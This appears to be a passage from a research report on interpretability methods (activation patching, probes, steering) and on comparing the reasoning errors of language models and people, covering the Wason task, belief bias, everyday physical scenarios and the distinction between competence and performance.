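*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes another risk of patching. Replacing part of a network's activity can produce a combination of activity that never occurs naturally. This is sometimes harmless, but it can also activate a pathway that the network doesn't normally use and still give the expected answer.

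Yu also tried to fix the untrained models by applying the same correction to their internal activity for every question. This failed on the causal benchmarks, even when the correction was a small network. It partly worked on two non-causal tasks, reducing the gap on one from 9 points to 1. So there may be a simple read-out problem in some tasks, but the evidence from causal questions is compatible with several explanations.

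### Probes for analogies

A probe can apparently find knowledge that a model doesn't use when answering. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama models on two kinds of analogy. The rhetorical task was to find phrases with parallel structure in Latin sermons by Augustine, and the narrative task was to match stories that illustrate the same proverb.

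The scores below are mean average precision, which is 1 when every correct match ranks above every incorrect one. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 could only be tested with prompts.

| Task | Probe of Llama 1B | Llama 1B with a prompt | GPT-5.2 with a prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 with a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rhetorical** | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| **Narrative** | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

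A serious confound weakens the evidence that the rhetorical result is a read-out failure, because the probe may have detected the position of phrases instead of their parallel structure. Parallel phrases usually stand close together, and a method that used only the distance between phrases scored 0.98, better than the probe. The probe used the model's activity from a reading of the whole sermon, so it could pick up which phrases were neighbours, whereas the prompts listed the candidates in random order to remove that clue. Comparing only phrases at equal distances would help to show whether the probe detected parallel structure.

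The agreement on the narrative task isn't very informative either. When prompted, Llama 1B ranked the correct story above an incorrect one in only 49% of pairs, about what random ordering would give, so its score of 0.35 may be close to chance. If so, the probe's similar score would suggest that the analogy is largely absent from Llama's activity, or that these simple probes can't find it. GPT-5.2 and Claude did much better, which shows that the stories contain enough information to identify the analogy.

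### Predicting errors from internal variables

An account of a model's internals is more convincing if it predicts when the model will fail. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested this mainly with Llama-3-8B. In one task, the model has to decide whether a price falls within a given range, which requires comparing the price with both the lower and upper limits.

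The researchers find the part of the model's activity that carries such a variable in familiar questions. When the model answers a new question, they copy that part of its activity into the model's processing of several familiar questions. If the model then gives the answers that the copied variable should produce, the variable is probably working as usual, and they predict that the model's answer to the new question is correct.

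A method's score is how often it ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one, so guessing scores 0.5. The table shows the scores on the price task with the usual dollar format and with a different currency format.

| Method of prediction | Usual format | Different format |
|---|---|---|
| **The model's confidence in its answer** | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| **A probe at the end of the prompt** | 0.96 | 0.63 |
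| **Copying the causal variable** | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The ordinary probe was the best predictor in the usual format, but it failed to generalise. It must have learned signals that accompany correct answers but play no part in how the model reaches them. Copying the causal variable was the best method in eight of the ten unfamiliar settings across five tasks. This supports the requirement in this report's definition of representation that the model use the pattern.

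The method needs a good account of the task's mechanism. It did slightly worse than the model's own confidence (0.79 against 0.81) on ordinary MMLU questions, which have little in common except their multiple-choice format. It also doesn't explain an error by itself, since the model may have computed the variable badly or something else in the new question may have overridden it. If copying the variable into familiar questions produces the right answer there, even though the model answered the new question wrong, the fault is probably in the read-out.

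### A repair that only changed the label

A successful internal repair can also be misleading. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) tested whether 18 models could tell if one statement follows from another or contradicts it. Twelve recognised fewer than 1% of the contradictions. The small model Llama-3.2-1B, their main example, labelled almost everything as "entailment", including the inference from "Alice is married to Bob" to "Alice is married to Alice".

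They tried to repair it with *steering*, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity. The pattern was the average difference between the model's activity on questions it got right and on questions it got wrong. When they applied the pattern only to the contradictions, accuracy rose from 0% to 100%.

Their *Cross-Rule Transfer* test applies the same pattern to questions about related rules that Llama already gets right, such as inferring that Bob is a friend of Alice if Alice is a friend of Bob. Accuracy on 500 of these questions fell from 99.6% to 40.4% because Llama labelled 298 of them as contradictions. The steering had changed the label but not the reasoning. Adding the pattern only at the final label produced the whole repair, whereas adding it only during the written reasoning had no effect. Simply making the word "contradiction" more likely gave the same results on other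 benchmarks.

A model that always answers "entailment" would match the original 99.6%, which the paper describes as competence, so the steering may not have damaged any real skill. The test is better at detecting a change in label preference than at measuring lost ability.

Llama also seems to have had some relevant information. When the researchers made "contradiction" more likely on all 16,384 questions, Llama made 5,196 errors, all on entailments. It must therefore have labelled all 4,957 contradictions correctly, along with about 55% of the 11,427 entailments. The same adjustment changed Llama's answer on every contradiction but on fewer than half of the entailments, so its original preference for "entailment" must have been weaker on the contradictions, perhaps only because of a surface clue such as a repeated name.

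If so, part of the failure was a read-out problem caused by a badly placed threshold. A table of steering strengths lists 100% accuracy at three weaker settings, apparently with the pattern applied to every question. But according to the text, no strength fixed the contradictions without harming the entailments, so either the table or the text must be wrong. This is worth resolving because perfect accuracy at a weak setting would mean that Llama could already separate the two kinds of question.

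### What answers can establish about internals

No behavioural result identifies a mechanism completely, but some results justify stronger internal claims than others.

| Behavioural result | Internal claim it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated success on one version and failure on a matched one | The model doesn't use one adequate procedure for both | Whether information is absent, misread or handled separately |
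| A reminder that doesn't give away the answer restores it | The model had much of what it needed | Why it didn't use it |
| The same unusual wrong answer on both versions | The two answers probably have a common source | Whether that source is a fact, a rule or a habit |
| Training on one version also improves the other | The two versions share part of a mechanism | How large that part is |
| Training on one version leaves the other unchanged | The training didn't change anything that both versions use | Whether they shared a mechanism beforehand |
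| Correct answers on every version | The model has what it needs for the tested range | Whether it has one mechanism or many |

The first result is the most common in this field and the one researchers most often overinterpret. A failure on the birds doesn't show that a model merely recites, because people's answers also depend on content. It doesn't show a fractured representation either, because missing information or a bad read-out could produce the same two answers.

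Training experiments are more informative because they change one answer directly and show whether the other changes too. Their results still depend on the training method, as the reversal curse and the planet experiment illustrate, so a failure to transfer may reflect what the training did as well as how the model represented the subject beforehand.

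## How people do on the same kinds of test

Many arguments that language models lack understanding have this form:

1. Anyone with a coherent understanding of a rule does equally well on equivalent problems that depend on it.
2. Language models do unequally well on equivalent problems.
3. So language models lack a coherent understanding of the rule.

The evidence so far is mostly about how unequally models perform. The argument also depends on the claim that understanding leads to equal success, which can be tested on people. Few would deny that adults understand what an even number is and know that soup cools on a table. If adults also perform unequally, either the claim is false or they understand less than we think.

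### Cards, arguments and even numbers

In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7. The rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other, and the solver must choose which cards to turn over to check it. The answer is D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people choose D, but they choose 3 much more often than 7, although nothing behind the 3 could break the rule. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) reports that even mathematics students and academic mathematicians were right less than half the time.

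People do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. The cards to check are beer and 16, which correspond to D and 7. The two versions aren't perfectly equivalent, though, because solvers have to find out whether the letter rule is true, but they only have to catch people breaking the drinking rule, which is already in force.

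Judging arguments provides a closer match:

- All students read. Some people who read also write essays. Therefore some students write essays.
- All students read. Some people who read are professors. Therefore some students are professors.

Both arguments are invalid because the readers in the second sentence might not include any students. People often accept the one about essays but are much less likely to accept the one about professors. Psychologists call this *belief bias*. In a study by Evans and colleagues, people wrongly accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable.

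People can also misapply a rule they can state. In *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* (2013), the psychologist Gary Lupyan reports that some educated adults classify 798 as odd, and that a sizeable minority think 400 is more even than 798. People made these errors with and without time pressure, including some who could state the rule in full. Nearly all adults know that only the last digit matters, according to a University of Wisconsin–Madison article about the research (Barncard, 2013). These errors cast some doubt on the idea of keystone questions, which assumes that people who answer a few well-chosen questions correctly will also use the concept correctly.

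### The same problems for people and models

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave new problems of these kinds to people and to five language models: Chinchilla, three versions of PaLM 2, and GPT-3.5. They also included simpler inferences, such as whether seas are bigger or smaller than puddles if puddles are bigger than seas. People and models usually got these right, and the content made no significant difference to their accuracy.

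People and all five models judged arguments more accurately when the believable answer was also the logical one. Believability mattered more on the harder tasks. People and models also tended to misjudge the same arguments, even after the researchers controlled for believability and validity.

On the card task, everyone had to choose exactly two of the four cards, so guessing would succeed one time in six. Overall, people did not do significantly better than that. The slowest 15% of people, who took more than 80 seconds, did better than chance with realistic rules but not with arbitrary ones. The models were generally more accurate than people. All five did better with realistic rules, although the advantage was only marginally significant for two of them.

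Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for the similarity. The models may have copied faulty inferences from human writing. Or people and models may both have learned to rely on content because it usually helps, since most of what they encounter is familiar and believable. Their results are consistent with both explanations.

People and models also made different errors. People tended to choose the two cards named in the rule. Models did this less often, but more often chose a card the rule didn't apply to, such as F. So the effect of content doesn't by itself show that people and models solve these problems in the same way.

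### Soup on the stove and soup on the table

Logic puzzles are unusual, and people might do better in everyday situations. Studdiford and Lupyan tested this by giving 142 people and 46 models short scenarios about things like soup, wagons and compass directions. Each scenario had a blank for either the outcome or the cause, and two options for filling it. There were 433 prompts in 11 categories, and each person answered 55, so about 18 people answered each prompt.

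People were right 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They scored 92% when an action changed an object's state and 79% when it didn't. They scored 88% when an action changed an object's position and 70% when it didn't. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, significantly better than people.

Small changes in wording sometimes had huge effects. The table gives some of the human scores, including two from a follow-up in which only the object changed.

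| Scenario | Expected answer | People who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| The soup is on the stove. Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets ___. | warmer | 85% |
| The soup is on the table. Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets ___. | colder | 31% |
| The soup is on the ___. Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets colder. | table | 95% |
| The coffee is on the table. Ali turns on the stove. The coffee gets ___. | colder | 79% |
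| The stew is on the table. Ali turns on the stove. The stew gets ___. | colder | under 1% |
| A bowling ball is close to Ali, who throws it. The ball is now ___ Ali. | close to | 10% |

For the 95% result, the options were "table" and "stove", so a solver only had to know that a lit stove doesn't make soup colder. The result therefore doesn't show that people had the knowledge needed to predict the outcome but failed to use it.

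Some of the wrong answers may also be sensible. On the bowling ball question, 90% of people were marked wrong because the expected answer assumes that nobody can throw a bowling ball far, which is a questionable basis for marking them wrong. Readers also expect a story to mention the stove for a reason. Stew normally goes on a stove to warm up, whereas coffee often comes from a machine, so they may assume that Ali is about to put the stew there. The instructions may have encouraged this by asking for "the most likely word/phrase" to fill the blank, which could mean the most likely continuation of the story. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that the problems are somewhat ambiguous.

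The suggestion that a painting brings to mind an indoor scene doesn't fit the paper's own results. If people think in terms of left and right indoors, they should do better with left and right when the object is nearby. But they scored 67% with nearby objects and 75% with distant ones. The reported scores were higher for distant objects with both kinds of direction, although the paper's discussion states the opposite.

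### Did people and models make the same errors?

Gemma-4-12B matched the human answers best, but it was right only 61% of the time. Studdiford and Lupyan measured how strongly the model preferred the correct option, and this correlated with human accuracy at 0.89 across the 22 combinations of category and question type.

Models matched people less closely within categories. Averaged across the 42 open models, when a model's preference for the correct option was one standard deviation higher, human accuracy was only 2.7 percentage points higher. For Gemma-4-12B, the published coefficients imply a difference of about 9 points. Human accuracy varied by about 20 points from prompt to prompt, so the models mostly matched people in the kinds of problem they got wrong, and much less in the particular problems.

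The more accurate frontier models matched people's errors less closely, partly because a model that gets 90% right has few errors to match. But DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer reasoning on prompts that more people had missed, even after the researchers controlled for the category of prompt. So problems that were hard for people seem to have required more work from the model too, although it usually solved them.

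Careless guessing can't explain all the human errors. Studdiford and Lupyan repeated the test with another 70 people and asked them some of the questions twice. The odds of a wrong answer the second time were 3.84 times as high if the first answer had been wrong. Some people also defended their wrong answers in writing. (The paper says that the researchers repeated only the questions people had got wrong, but this comparison also requires repeats of questions they had got right. The methods section gives 49 people and 25 models, perhaps from an earlier draft.)

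Consistent errors rule out momentary lapses, but they don't show that people lack the rule. For example, somebody who thinks that Ali will put the stew on the stove will give the same answer twice and can easily defend it.

### Disabling parts of the models

Studdiford and Lupyan also looked for the cause of the human-like pattern inside the models. They examined *attention heads*, the components that carry out a transformer's attention. (The paper sometimes calls them neurons.) They used the following procedure:

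1. Take a prompt such as "The painting is North of Ali" and write three versions that change the correct answer, for instance by replacing "North" with "South".
2. Write three more versions that shouldn't change the answer, for instance by replacing "painting" with "mountain".
3. Copy one head's activity from each version into the model's processing of the original, and measure how much its preference between the two options changes.
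4. Call a head *structure-sensitive* if the changes that matter have more effect, and *content-sensitive* if the irrelevant ones do.
5. Disable the most content-sensitive heads, the most structure-sensitive heads or a random selection, and see how well the model's answers still match people's.

Disabling content-sensitive heads quickly reduced the models' match with people. Disabling structure-sensitive heads reduced it less than disabling random ones. The same differences appeared when the researchers combined results from 15 models. They conclude that the models resemble people because the models match patterns, and that people probably do much the same.

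At least part of this result has a simpler explanation. Content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, so disabling them may disrupt all later layers. Disabling them also lowered the models' accuracy more than disabling structure-sensitive or random heads did, which suggests general damage. A fairer control would disable random heads that are in the same layers and affect the output as much as the content-sensitive heads do.

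The experiment shows that these models contain heads that respond to the structure of a problem, so they may represent that structure abstractly even when they make errors. The evidence about people is indirect, because the experiment only disabled parts of models. It also doesn't show how GPT-5.2 works, because outsiders can't examine its internals.

### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, what a system knows or can compute, from *performance*, what it does on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in the 1960s. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" despite knowing how to conjugate "swim".

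Psychologists have found that infants stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface, which suggests they know that things fall. Infants still drop their favourite toys, but this may be because they have poor control of their hands, which the staring test doesn't depend on.

The same approach can confirm that a competence is missing. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers taught sign language to one called Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Anyone could excuse any failure by a model as a performance problem, so the excuse is worth taking seriously only if the person making it names an obstacle and predicts that removing it will help.

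Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, argue that researchers apply the distinction between performance and competence to models in only one direction. Researchers readily accept that a model can succeed without competence, for instance by memorising answers, but seldom consider that it might fail despite being competent. Millière and Rathkopf also object to the assumption that a method must be shallow because it differs from the human one. For example, an adding procedure that works for all numbers is general even if people add differently.

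### How a comparison can be unfair

People often get more help than models on these tests. In a study by Lakretz and colleagues, people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in complicated sentences. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were given only the test sentences. When Lampinen later put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on harder sentences.

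The answer format can also hide a model's abilities. Hu and Frank asked models which of two sentences was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and also checked which one the models gave a higher probability. Comparing probabilities often gave better results than asking, because a model may track grammar without being good at answering questions about it. Similarly, when Lampinen and colleagues used the models' raw probabilities to score the arguments, several models classified every argument as valid, which would hide any effect of content.

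Time to work matters for both people and models. Millière and Rathkopf compare a model that must answer immediately with a student who has to solve a maths problem without pen and paper. Unlike a model, a person may get tired during a long test, a difference that *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out for algorithms in general.

Studdiford and Lupyan also tested people and models under different conditions. People answered 55 questions in one sitting, so earlier questions could influence later answers, while the models saw each question separately. People read the scenario before they saw the options, but the models received both together. These differences probably can't explain why people and models did badly on the same categories, but they make the gap between 71% and 90% harder to interpret.

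Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or adapting the task to each. For the soup questions, a researcher could give people and models the same few worked examples. Comprehension checks, like those for base-9 addition, would also help.

A comparison can also be unfair because nobody measured how well people do. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* discusses a bias called "anthropofabulation", judging other systems against an exaggerated idea of what people can do. The potemkin study may be an example, since it had no human scores.

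Even when human data exist, they can be incomplete in important ways. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) compares people and models on puzzles in which the solver produces a grid and states the rule behind it. People produced the right grid 73% of the time. When the grid was right and the stated rule could be classified, it was the rule the puzzle's designer intended about 91% of the time. But the original experiment didn't collect rules from people whose grids were wrong. We therefore can't separate competence from performance in those cases, because we don't know how many of these people had found the rule but slipped when filling in the grid.

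### What the human errors mean

If people understand these everyday situations and still do better on some than on others, then understanding doesn't guarantee equal success, and the argument at the start of this section fails. But human errors don't make the models' answers coherent. A model that adds pencils correctly but not chickens has failed to use one procedure for both. Human errors undermine only the further conclusions that the model doesn't understand addition at all, or that its errors are unlike ours.

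There are at least three ways to interpret the human errors. The tests may mark reasonable answers as wrong. People may rely on familiar patterns and lack an abstract model of these situations, as many critics say of language models. Or people and models may both have the ability but use it inconsistently. Studdiford and Lupyan favour the view that everyday reasoning is mostly pattern matching, but don't deny that people can form abstract models.

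These interpretations predict different results if researchers clarify the question, give people more time, or train them on one version.

| Interpretation | Adding "the soup stays on the table" | More time and a request to check | Practice with soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The test is too strict** | Most people now say "colder" | People keep their answers and give sensible reasons | Teaches them what the tester means |
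| **People lack an abstract model** | Little improvement | Little improvement | Helps with soup but not with unrelated objects |
| **People express a competence unevenly** | Some improvement, because it acts as a reminder | People correct many of their own errors | Helps with other objects too |

The evidence is mixed. On Wason's task, slower people did better with realistic rules, which suggests they had a competence that took time to use. But they stayed near chance with arbitrary rules, and paying a bonus for correct answers made no significant difference. People who took longer may also have been better at such problems to begin with. With the everyday scenarios, Studdiford and Lupyan say that people can recognise their mistakes on reflection. But their repeat test asked people to justify their answers and didn't try to help them find the error, so this remains to be shown.

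Clarifying the question has reduced models' errors. In a standard test, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and should expect chocolate. If the bag is transparent, the person can see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 often failed to take this into account. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes work by Pi and colleagues, who found that many such errors disappeared when the prompt stated what the change implied. Those models could track what somebody believes, but often didn't infer that a transparent bag lets people see inside.

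With models, researchers can also intervene on the internals, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, consider the strongest evidence for claims about a model's abilities. An obvious next experiment is to strengthen Studdiford and Lupyan's structure-sensitive heads while a model answers the question about soup on the table. If it then answers "colder", and also gets the stew and the compass directions right, it probably already had the abstract information but gave it too little weight.
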